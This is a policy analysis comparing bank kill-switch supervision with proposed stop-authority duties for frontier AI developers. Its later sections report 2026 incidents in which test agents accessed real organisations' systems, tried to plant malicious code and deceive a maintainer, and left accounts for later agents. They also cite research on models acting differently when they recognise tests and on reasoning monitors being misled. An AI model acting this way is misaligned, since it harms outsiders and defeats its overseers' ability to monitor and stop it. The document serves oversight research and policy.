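The survey suggests that many bankers see stopping a system and reporting its failures as the areas where they have most left to do. The two figures add up to 72%, but they do not show how many banks lack a kill switch, because the bankers were ranking their own weaknesses. A banker whose bank has a good switch could still name it if everything else were better, and one whose bank has no switch could name failure reporting. The 38% did not mention kill switches, so their answers do not show whether their banks have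 one.

### A model examination of a payments agent

Suppose a bank has an AI agent that pays invoices for its business customers. The agent compares each invoice with the customer's order and, if the two match, pays up to $25,000 without human approval. In a ten-hour day it makes 6,000 payments averaging $2,000, which is ten payments, or $20,000, a minute.

An examiner wants to know whether the bank could stop an AI system. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's note on an industry list of 230 control objectives, predicts that examiners will ask where each control is and who owns it, and that "narrative explanations will not suffice". The table applies that test to the six parts of intervention authority.

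| Part | Evidence that would count | Answer that would prove nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder | The duty roster for dates the examiner picks, and a phone call to whoever is on duty now | "The AI governance committee oversees the agent" |
| Defined power | A signed delegation that the holder and her manager describe in the same way | "We encourage staff to escalate concerns" |
| Trigger | The alarm log for the past 90 days, with the time and outcome of each response | A dashboard with no threshold on it |
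| Technical means | A timed drill that runs until the last payment has left | A demonstration on a test system that isn't connected to any payments |
| Fallback | A morning of payments made by the staff who would take over | "We would go back to manual processing" |
| Evidence | Reports of earlier drills, including failed ones, dated after the latest upgrade | "We have never needed the switch" |

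#### The roster and the interviews

The examiner starts with the roster because it is quick to check. She picks an ordinary Tuesday, the last Friday of a month (when many customers pay wages) and a day in the August holidays. If the roster names the same person on all three days and that person was abroad in August, nobody at the bank held intervention authority that day. She then rings the number for the current shift and records a finding if the call goes to voicemail.

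The examiner interviews the head of payments and her manager separately, and asks each of them who could suspend the AI agent if it looked faulty on a payday morning, and whose permission that person would need. The written delegation gives the head of payments full authority. If the manager says that of course she would check with him first, the delegation does not describe how the bank really works, and suspending the agent will have to wait until she finds him.

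Examiners can also ask about the last time someone stopped a system that turned out to be working properly. If the bank thanked that person, or at least didn't punish them, it gave its staff a better reason to intervene than any written policy could. If nobody can recall such a case, either the bank has had very few false alarms or its staff are reluctant to stop systems.

#### The alarm

The bank's alarm goes off when recipients' banks return more than 2% of payments. Returned payments come back a day later, and by then the agent has made another 6,000 payments totaling $12 million. The alarm would also miss fraud, because a criminal who has persuaded the agent to pay the wrong account will not return the money.

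A better measure is the share of payments going to accounts that the customer has never paid before. Suppose this is normally 3%. The agent makes 150 payments every 15 minutes, so four or five of them will usually go to new accounts. The bank could set the alarm at 15 payments (10%). If payments to new accounts are independent of each other, chance alone would set it off about once in two years, which is rare enough for staff to take it seriously. Real payments aren't always independent, since a customer may take on twenty new suppliers in one morning. There will therefore be more false alarms than this.

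The examiner can test the new alarm without involving the agent. She asks the bank to take a day of old payments, change a fifth of the recipients to new accounts and run the data through the monitoring system. The system should raise the alarm within the first 15 minutes. She then checks the log of real alarms to see how staff respond to them. If staff closed 40 alarms in 90 days, each within a minute and without a note, nobody is acting on the alarms.

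#### The timed drill

The examiner and one senior manager agree on a time for the drill and tell nobody else. The bank raises a false alarm at 10:00, and the staff respond as they would to a real one. The agent is working properly, so the payments it sends in the meantime are correct, and customers experience only a short delay.

| Time | Event | Payments sent since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The alarm goes off | 0 |
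| 10:03 | An analyst acknowledges it | 30 |
| 10:07 | The analyst reaches the deputy, because the head of payments is in a meeting | 70 |
| 10:12 | The deputy decides to suspend the agent | 120 |
| 10:14 | An engineer disables the agent | 140 |
| 10:26 | The last payment leaves the queue | 260 |

The bank disabled the agent within two minutes of deciding to, in line with its stated policy. But the agent had already placed 12 minutes' worth of payments in a queue run by a different system, which kept sending them after the agent was off. Of the $520,000 sent since the alarm, $240,000 went out after the engineer used the switch, and a drill that ended at 10:14 would not have shown those payments.

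Based on these results, the first fix should be a control that freezes the queue together with the agent, which would save 12 minutes. Giving the deputy direct access to the switch would save perhaps two. The five minutes the deputy took to decide are harder to shorten, and trying may be unwise, because she used them to check whether a large customer had changed its suppliers.

The examiner should also look at how the engineer disabled the agent. If the agent shares a login with the software that pays wages, blocking that login stops the wages too, and a deputy who knows this will hesitate on payday. Giving the agent its own login avoids this. If the agent can pass work to other agents, the drill should continue until they have stopped too. The access log for the hour after the agent was disabled will show whether anything was still acting on its instructions.

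#### Working without the agent, and starting it again

Twelve employees are supposed to take over from the agent. Each can make about 15 payments an hour, or 180 together, while the agent makes 600, so after four hours the bank is about 1,680 payments behind. This may be acceptable if the plan specifies which payments come first, such as wages and taxes due that day. If the plan doesn't include the shortfall, that suggests nobody has calculated it.

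The examiner asks when each of the twelve last made a payment by hand. Some may have changed jobs since the bank introduced the agent, and others may have expired logins or a personal limit of $500. These small faults take an afternoon to fix, but they could easily add half a day to a real suspension.

Restarting the agent is also risky. In four hours the staff have paid 720 invoices, worth about $1.4 million. If the agent's records still show those invoices as unpaid, it will pay them again. A drill should therefore include the restart and a check for duplicate payments, and should record who approved the restart and why.

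The most reassuring record an examiner can find is often a failed drill that the bank repeated after fixing the fault. Three years of perfect results might mean that the controls are excellent, or that the staff knew the dates in advance. A supplier's certificate is weak evidence because the supplier tested its own product, not the bank's queue, roster or logins.

### Whether the existing tools are enough

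None of these tests needs new powers or new technology. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a similar view of examination in general. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that federal guidance has stopped short of rules on AI, but examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC's decision not to treat AI as a separate category of risk fits this view.

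Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as acting Comptroller until early 2025, disagrees and argues that AI does not fit the old categories. His view has some support in the payments agent, which is partly a model, partly a supplier's service and partly something like an employee with a spending limit. A bank might have the model team check its accuracy, the purchasing team check the contract and the security team check its login. Each team could report its own part in order without anyone noticing the 12-minute queue. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, left the question open in May 2026. Tolomia quotes her as saying that supervisors should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

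Harker seems to have the stronger argument about stopping a system. An examiner doesn't need to decide what kind of thing the agent is before asking who can stop it, how long that takes and who does the work afterwards. The old categories are a bigger problem for validation, where the bank has to show in advance that the system is fit for its purpose. They also cause trouble if each specialist examiner looks only at her own area, but a single drill that follows a payment from the alarm to the end of the queue largely avoids that.

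The tools are less useful if examiners can't act on what they find. In 2026, the OCC and the FDIC raised the bar for supervisory criticism to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Comptroller Jonathan Gould called the changes a "return to risk-based supervision" in the OCC announcement. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants the agencies to scrap the changes because of the risks from AI, Law360 reported.

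The model examination gives both sides some support. Most of the answers that prove nothing are documents, so the agencies have a point when they say that examiners spent too much effort on paperwork. A bank that rewrote a poorly worded policy after a formal finding would be no better at stopping its agent. But being slow to stop an agent is a different kind of weakness from lacking a document, and the new test may treat them alike because neither has yet caused the bank a loss.

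The examiner can require a correction only if she can argue that the weakness could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. That argument would probably fail if the bank earned $500 million a year. The $520,000 that left during the drill is about a tenth of one percent of that, and the bank could recover some of the money even if every payment had been wrong.

Her case is much stronger if nothing limits the agent's speed. Suppose the payment system accepts up to 20 payments a second, and a fault makes the agent keep sending payments at that rate, much as Knight Capital's order router kept sending orders. At $2,000 each, the agent would send $40,000 a second, or about $62 million over the 26 minutes of the drill. That is an eighth of the bank's annual profit. An examiner with limited powers should therefore ask about technical limits first, because without them a slow stop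 that would otherwise be an inconvenience can become a material risk.

She also can't base her argument on the OCC's framework, because the OCC bars examiners from issuing an MRA for "non-compliance" with any guidance, although they may cite guidance as an example of sound practice. If the agent does have a speed limit, she can probably only record the queue as a supervisory observation, and the bank may leave the queue as it is.

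## What a similar duty on frontier developers would contain

No public authority examines a frontier developer as closely as the OCC examines a national bank. Several laws include provisions on who can stop an AI system, but none requires a developer to practise stopping one.

### What existing law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a switch. *Article 14*, its provision on human oversight, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that score individuals' credit. The company that builds such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". They must also be able to disregard or reverse a single output.

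Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. The organisation must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank using a loan system would therefore get the stop button from the supplier but have to appoint someone to use it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a maximum time for stopping the system or requires anyone to test the button.

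The bank also has some time to prepare because the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. The law firm Cooley says this amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

A general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system, so the AI Act has a separate chapter for it. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It must also assign particular senior people to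 own, monitor and check these risks. But the code does not require it to give any one of them the power to stop a model, and does not require a shutdown drill.

The European Commission has had its full enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. The power to restrict or withdraw a model is stronger than the power under DORA, because the order goes to the developer instead of to its customers one by one. It is weaker before release, since the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development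 or prototyping before they reach the market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It doesn't have to name an officer who can halt training, but if it does, the state can fine the developer up to $1 million for ignoring that commitment. California is still working out how to implement the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices will matter well beyond its borders.

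New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's law. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York put the new oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office's staff will therefore have colleagues who know how to inspect controls, but the act doesn't require developers to have a shutdown control.

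An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given developers such a duty. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown, consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure, make senior staff responsible for compliance and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

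| Law or code | Named person | Power to stop | Test of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers with authority, at the organisation using the system | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
| EU code of practice | Senior people responsible for risk, but not for stopping | A duty not to proceed if risk is unacceptable | No |
| SB 53 (California) | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | No | No |
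| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Senior staff responsible for compliance | Yes, including training | No drill, but a yearly outside audit |

### What developers say about their own power to stop

Developers' published policies are clearer about who approves a release than about who can stop a system already in use. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision after a group of employees advises on safety. OpenAI had earlier announced that a committee of its board could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 leaves the decision to a governance body that it does not name.

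Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", which is close to having a named holder. The third version, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized that change in a list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin also objected that a second Anthropic document, written as a compliance framework, contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

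Some flexibility is useful, because a developer in 2023 could hardly have written good triggers for the models of 2026. But a company that can rewrite its promise to stop as a trigger approaches has not really bound itself. And where the chief executive decides whether to stop a model, that same person answers to investors for its revenue. This is similar to having the head of a trading desk monitor that desk's traders, which ESMA would not accept as independent monitoring.

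Developers clearly can stop when they want to. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on its successors, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training after models misbehaved (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before the company uses a new model internally, and software that blocks some of the model's actions, much as a pre-trade control blocks an order. These are planned delays and routine filters, so they are poor evidence of how quickly anyone could stop a system in an emergency outside working hours.

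### A specimen duty

A duty on developers that borrowed from banking might have eight parts:

1. **Officer and deputy.** The developer names an officer who can stop its systems, and a deputy for every hour the officer is away. Citigroup's usual monitoring team was on leave on the morning of its $444 billion error.
2. **Separate powers.** The officer can stop training, internal use, the public service or one customer's agents without stopping the others. A trader who can only cancel everything will cancel another desk's hedges too.
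3. **Triggers.** The developer decides before training which measurements oblige the officer to act, and cannot loosen them later without outside review. Banks can't argue about how many back-testing exceptions are too many, because the Basel Committee settled the number beforehand.
4. **Maximum time.** Each power has a time limit, which runs from the alarm until the system's last action. Knight Capital lost about $10 million for every minute its staff spent looking for the fault.
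5. **Drills.** The developer practises each kind of stop twice a year and after any major change, sometimes without warning its staff. RTS 6 already makes trading firms test their controls every year.
6. **Fallback.** Users who depend on a model can return to an earlier version or to some other tested arrangement. TSB had no way back once it had moved its customers' data, and exit plans take months.
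7. **Protection from commercial pressure.** The officer reports to the board, earns no bonus for launches or sales, and faces no penalty for a stop made in good faith. A model reviewer whose bonus depends on lending volume is likely to describe a serious flaw as a minor limitation.
8. **Evidence.** An outside examiner can see the alarms, drills and stops, choose which dates to check and run a drill. Under the UK senior managers regime, a bank can have perfect records of who is responsible for a system that this person cannot stop.

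SB 1047 contained early versions of several of these parts, but it did not require a deputy, a drill, a time limit in minutes or protection for the person who decides.

#### Four powers, four time limits

The time limits below are illustrative. They depend on how fast each system can do harm and on who suffers when it stops.

| Power over | What a stop involves | Who bears the cost | Time limit |
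|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pausing the run at its latest saved copy | The developer, in idle chips | 1 hour |
| Internal use | Cutting the model off from the company's code, computers and other agents | The developer's staff | 5 minutes |
| Public service | Returning users to the previous model, or closing the service | Everyone who relies on the model | 30 minutes |
| One customer's agents | Revoking that customer's access | The customer and the people it serves | 5 minutes |

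The time limit is short for internal use because the model may be working on the developer's security or on its successor, and a false alarm delays employees by only a few hours. The limit is longer for the public service because an abrupt halt could interrupt fraud checks at hundreds of banks.

A thirty-minute limit still allows many actions. If customers run 50,000 agents on one model and each agent takes four actions a minute, the agents will take 6 million actions before the limit expires. If a fault makes one action in 10,000 harmful, 600 of those actions will be harmful. If the fault affects only one customer with 200 agents, the officer can cut off that customer within five minutes, after at most 4,000 actions, without affecting other customers.

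When the fault affects all agents, the officer could restrict them before suspending them. She might block payments and file deletions in the first five minutes, leave the agents able to read and draft, and then move users back to the previous model. She can block those actions only if the developer controls the tools that perform them. Where the customer controls the tools, as the bank did in the card dispute example, the contract should specify who blocks them and how the developer's officer reaches that person.

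#### Triggers that somebody else can read

Triggers are harder to write for a developer than for a bank. A bank and its supervisor count the same back-testing exceptions, but a developer may have to decide whether its models now do enough of its research to be considered dangerous, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that automate AI research, and it changed that threshold between one risk report and the next. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. If crossing it had required an officer to order a pause, the pause would have depended on whose judgment counted. The duty therefore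 needs a rule for disputes. One option is to require the officer to act when either the company or the examiner thinks a trigger has been met, and to let the board lift the pause only after giving written reasons.

Some triggers can be much simpler, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its test environment, which staff can detect by checking the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

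Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company did not identify the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This review found no other case as serious.

A time limit that starts when an alarm goes off would not have helped in the January case, because no alarm went off for about seven months. The developer should also have to report how long it took to notice each incident.

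#### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A pause costs $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. If the officer stops the run over a suspicious result and three days of investigation find nothing, she has spent $14.4 million and a competitor may have gained three days, whereas nobody would have known there was a decision to make if she had let the run continue.

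A clause against punishing the person with authority to intervene helps, but a company has many other ways to sideline her if her interventions cost it money. The board could require an outside examiner to agree before the company removes her. It could also set a yearly budget for false alarms, say ten days of idle chips, so that using some of it looks normal.

### What outside challenge can establish today

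Developers have recently done the most about the eighth part, evidence open to an outside examiner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. METR's reviews are the best available test of that comparison.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"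 and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

These findings are useful, and a company would probably not have published them about itself. They show which part of the argument matters most, and that the argument will get weaker as models improve. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, like a bank examiner who reads the policy on kill switches and finds gaps in it but doesn't ask for a drill. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

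Access has improved since then. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and that the company would have no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. METR shared its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

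An examination can be private and still be worth something, as bank examinations are. The public relies on a bank examiner because she works for a public authority that can compel the bank to answer and, eventually, to change. METR cannot compel a developer to do either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR lacks staff, independence and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the most serious, because a larger and more independent METR would still need Anthropic's permission for access.

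METR (2026) still criticised its host, Anthropic, concluding in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A bank in that position would have had to promise a correction, with a date and a person responsible for it. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

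Cotra points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make the kind of standardised claims an auditor can verify. No legal power would remove these limits, so even an examiner with all the OCC's powers would face them.

An examiner could still check the eight parts, most of which concern people and procedures. She can find out in an afternoon whether the deputy answers the phone on a Sunday and how many minutes pass before the last agent stops. How to tell whether a model is misaligned is still an open research question, so it would make sense to start with these checks while that research continues.

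### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Congress has not passed a duty like this one, but a developer has proposed parts of it. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for a law on frontier AI:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
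- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier developer.
- A much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before helping to build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei opposes a general pause. The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

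A government power to block internal use would fill the largest gap in existing law. Amodei wants that power to follow a defined administrative process so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. Such a process is fair to the developer but takes time, as the OCC's contested orders do. A fault that does its damage in an afternoon would be over before the first hearing. None of the five principles covers who inside the company can act that quickly, so the specimen duty would mostly add to the outline rather than repeat it.

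David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026. The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and licensed tests and withstand a 90-day wait, but a smaller rival might not be able to. A wait that applies to every company at the same level of capability also hurts a company that is catching up. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation draws such accusations. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call to slow down.

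Calvin's concern is that the law would be too lenient on Anthropic, rather than too harsh on its rivals. He objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a developer's model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. More generally, he replied that a company at the frontier can raise safety standards across the industry by example, and that Anthropic's commercially costly choices in favour of safety over the past year far outweigh the items on Calvin's list.

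Both criticisms are reasons to examine what a rule costs and whom it binds, regardless of who proposed it. Much of the specimen duty would cost little. Keeping one person on call for all 168 hours of the week takes five people working 40 hours each, a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. Keeping an old model running for customers and hosting a team of resident examiners are expensive. Lawmakers could limit those parts to the largest developers, as California did with its framework requirement. Capture would be a greater concern if the developers also chose the examiners or wrote the triggers without outside review.

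### When the power to stop is the danger

The duty described so far is meant to strengthen a developer's control over its models, but some customers see that control as a threat. The clearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

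On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

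Even someone who thinks the Pentagon treated Anthropic badly can take the argument seriously. A commander who relies on a model during an operation has good reason to worry that someone at a private company could switch it off or quietly change how it behaves. A hospital or a payment network might have the same worry. The specimen duty would require every frontier developer to have an officer who can switch its model off within minutes. A developer could then threaten a safety stop to win a dispute over price or politics, and an intruder who stole the officer's login could cut off thousands of organisations at once.

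The duty can reduce this danger but not remove it. The officer should be able to stop or restrict a system, but not to alter its behaviour without telling the customer, and should use this power only on listed safety grounds. Two people should approve any stop that affects the whole public service, unless the second can't be reached within the time limit. The examiner should receive the log of each stop within a day, so that a developer that invented a safety reason would have to defend it to someone with access to the evidence.

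For the most sensitive uses, the customer may insist on running the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot reach it. The power to stop the model then has to pass to the customer. A defence ministry that takes over this power should name its own officer and deputy, and run its own drills.

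## Where the comparison fails for general-purpose agents

The specimen duty borrows controls that banks built for narrower systems, in an industry that public authorities already supervised closely. Those controls rest on assumptions that usually hold inside a bank. Most of these assumptions are less reliable for general-purpose agents, and two sets of incidents in 2026 provide some of the first evidence of where they weaken.

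### The incidents of 2026

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how well AI agents could solve security puzzles on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

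AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alarm, but the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it, because AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents as they worked.

The other incidents happened at the developers themselves. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That same month, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four cases of unauthorised access. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

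AISI and Anthropic were both running security tests without the usual safeguards, so their incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They are better evidence of which controls fail once an agent misbehaves.

### A defined purpose

Validators can test a value-at-risk model because its purpose is fixed, whereas a general-purpose agent gets a new task with each request. The agent can also complete its task by unacceptable means. If an AISI agent had solved its puzzle through the outside software project, a test that counted solved puzzles would have recorded a success.

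A bank can make much of this assumption hold by defining each use separately. An agent that pays invoices has a narrow purpose even if the underlying model can do much more, and the bank can write down what the agent must not do. But someone has to remember to write these limits down, and in the four incidents at Anthropic, none of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to access.

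The developer is in a harder position because it doesn't know most of what its customers use the system for. It can test for forbidden conduct before release, but only in situations its staff have thought of. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

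### A few channels

Every order from a trading algorithm passes through the firm's own systems on its way to the exchange, so a check there covers all of them. But an agent with a browser and the ability to run code can reach any website its network allows, and it can open accounts that give it channels nobody approved. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on an outside platform, and later agents found and used them. Ending the first agent's run would not have removed those accounts, and AISI needed the platform's help to remove what the agents had left behind.

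The obvious remedy is to close the network and open only the connections a task needs. AISI now wants its staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reports that it paused its riskiest security tests, tightened access and added real-time monitoring. It was ready to resume most testing about nine weeks after the alarm.

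A payments agent can do its job almost as well on a closed network, but that restriction defeats much of the purpose of an agent that looks for new suppliers. Such an agent is useful precisely when it visits sites that nobody thought to list, so a firm that buys one has to accept more channels than it can check one by one.

### Losses that money can measure

A trading firm can set its limits in the same units as its losses. Knight Capital could measure its problem in dollars and sell the unwanted shares. In one of the cases at Anthropic, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A spending limit would not have blocked either action. A backup may restore deleted records, but once somebody has copied private data, the data's owner can only trust them to destroy the copy.

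Firms can set limits in other units. A bank could stop an agent from opening more than 200 customer files an hour, so a three-hour fault would expose at most 600 customers. It could also require approval for every deletion. Such limits control how many people are harmed much better than how severely, since one file may contain the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

The worst harms that people fear from frontier models, such as help with making a biological weapon, cannot be reversed or given a sensible price. The agent may not need a tool to cause them, because a written answer to the wrong person could be enough.

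### One operator running one copy

Knight's faulty program ran on eight servers that Knight owned. A frontier model may run as thousands of copies for thousands of customers, so the specimen duty gives the developer's officer separate powers over each kind of use. Those powers work as long as the developer runs the copies.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then download, run and alter the model. The developer can announce a recall but can't enforce it, and may not know who has a copy. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after publication, nobody has the authority or the technical means to withdraw every copy. The same is true if a thief steals the weights of a private model.

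Public weights can be an advantage for an individual bank, because a bank that runs its own copy of a model can stop it without a supplier's help. But once the weights are published, the developer can no longer stop the copies that others run.

The developer's last chance to intervene is therefore before publication, and the decision to publish deserves the same careful approval as a large payment that a bank cannot recall. The developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. AISI assessed this method on public models that work with proteins and found that it worked but might not last if someone trains the model further on other data, which anyone who holds the weights can do.

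After a developer publishes a model, a cloud company can still refuse to run it, and a bank can refuse its connections. But people can combine models from different developers. Anand and colleagues report that the security company CrowdStrike believed a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Anthropic could close a Claude Code account, but it had no power over the other agent.

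### A system that behaves the same when watched

Unlike a value-at-risk model, which gives the same estimate whether or not an examiner is present, a frontier model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

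Some of this apparently rapid progress may be real, but the researchers could not tell whether the newer Anthropic models were better behaved or better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. A bank examiner would have the same difficulty interpreting a clean record from a system that could detect when it was being tested.

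Questioning the model isn't enough either. The researchers also took the transcript of the original incident, added evidence that the target was a real person and let Mythos 5 continue. It often continued the attack, even though, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm someone real. An examiner who interviewed the model as she would interview the head of payments might hear the right answers and still not learn how the model would act.

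An instruction is not a reliable way to stop an agent either. When the researchers added a section to the model's working notes with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An operator would normally give such an order directly, and the model might then obey more often. Still, a stop should cut off the agent's access, so that it works whether or not the agent obeys.

Monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works have a related weakness. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, one of this kind missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the misbehaviour reliably. It therefore seems safer to judge an agent by its actions than by its stated reasons.

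Timed drills also remain useful, because the time an engineer needs to cancel a login doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the drill. An agent could lengthen that time by resisting, for instance by setting up a second login beforehand. AISI reported that none of its agents tried to break out of the sealed environment or attack its own systems, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four cases. These findings are reassuring about the models of mid-2026 but may not hold for later ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

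### A licence and permanent examiners

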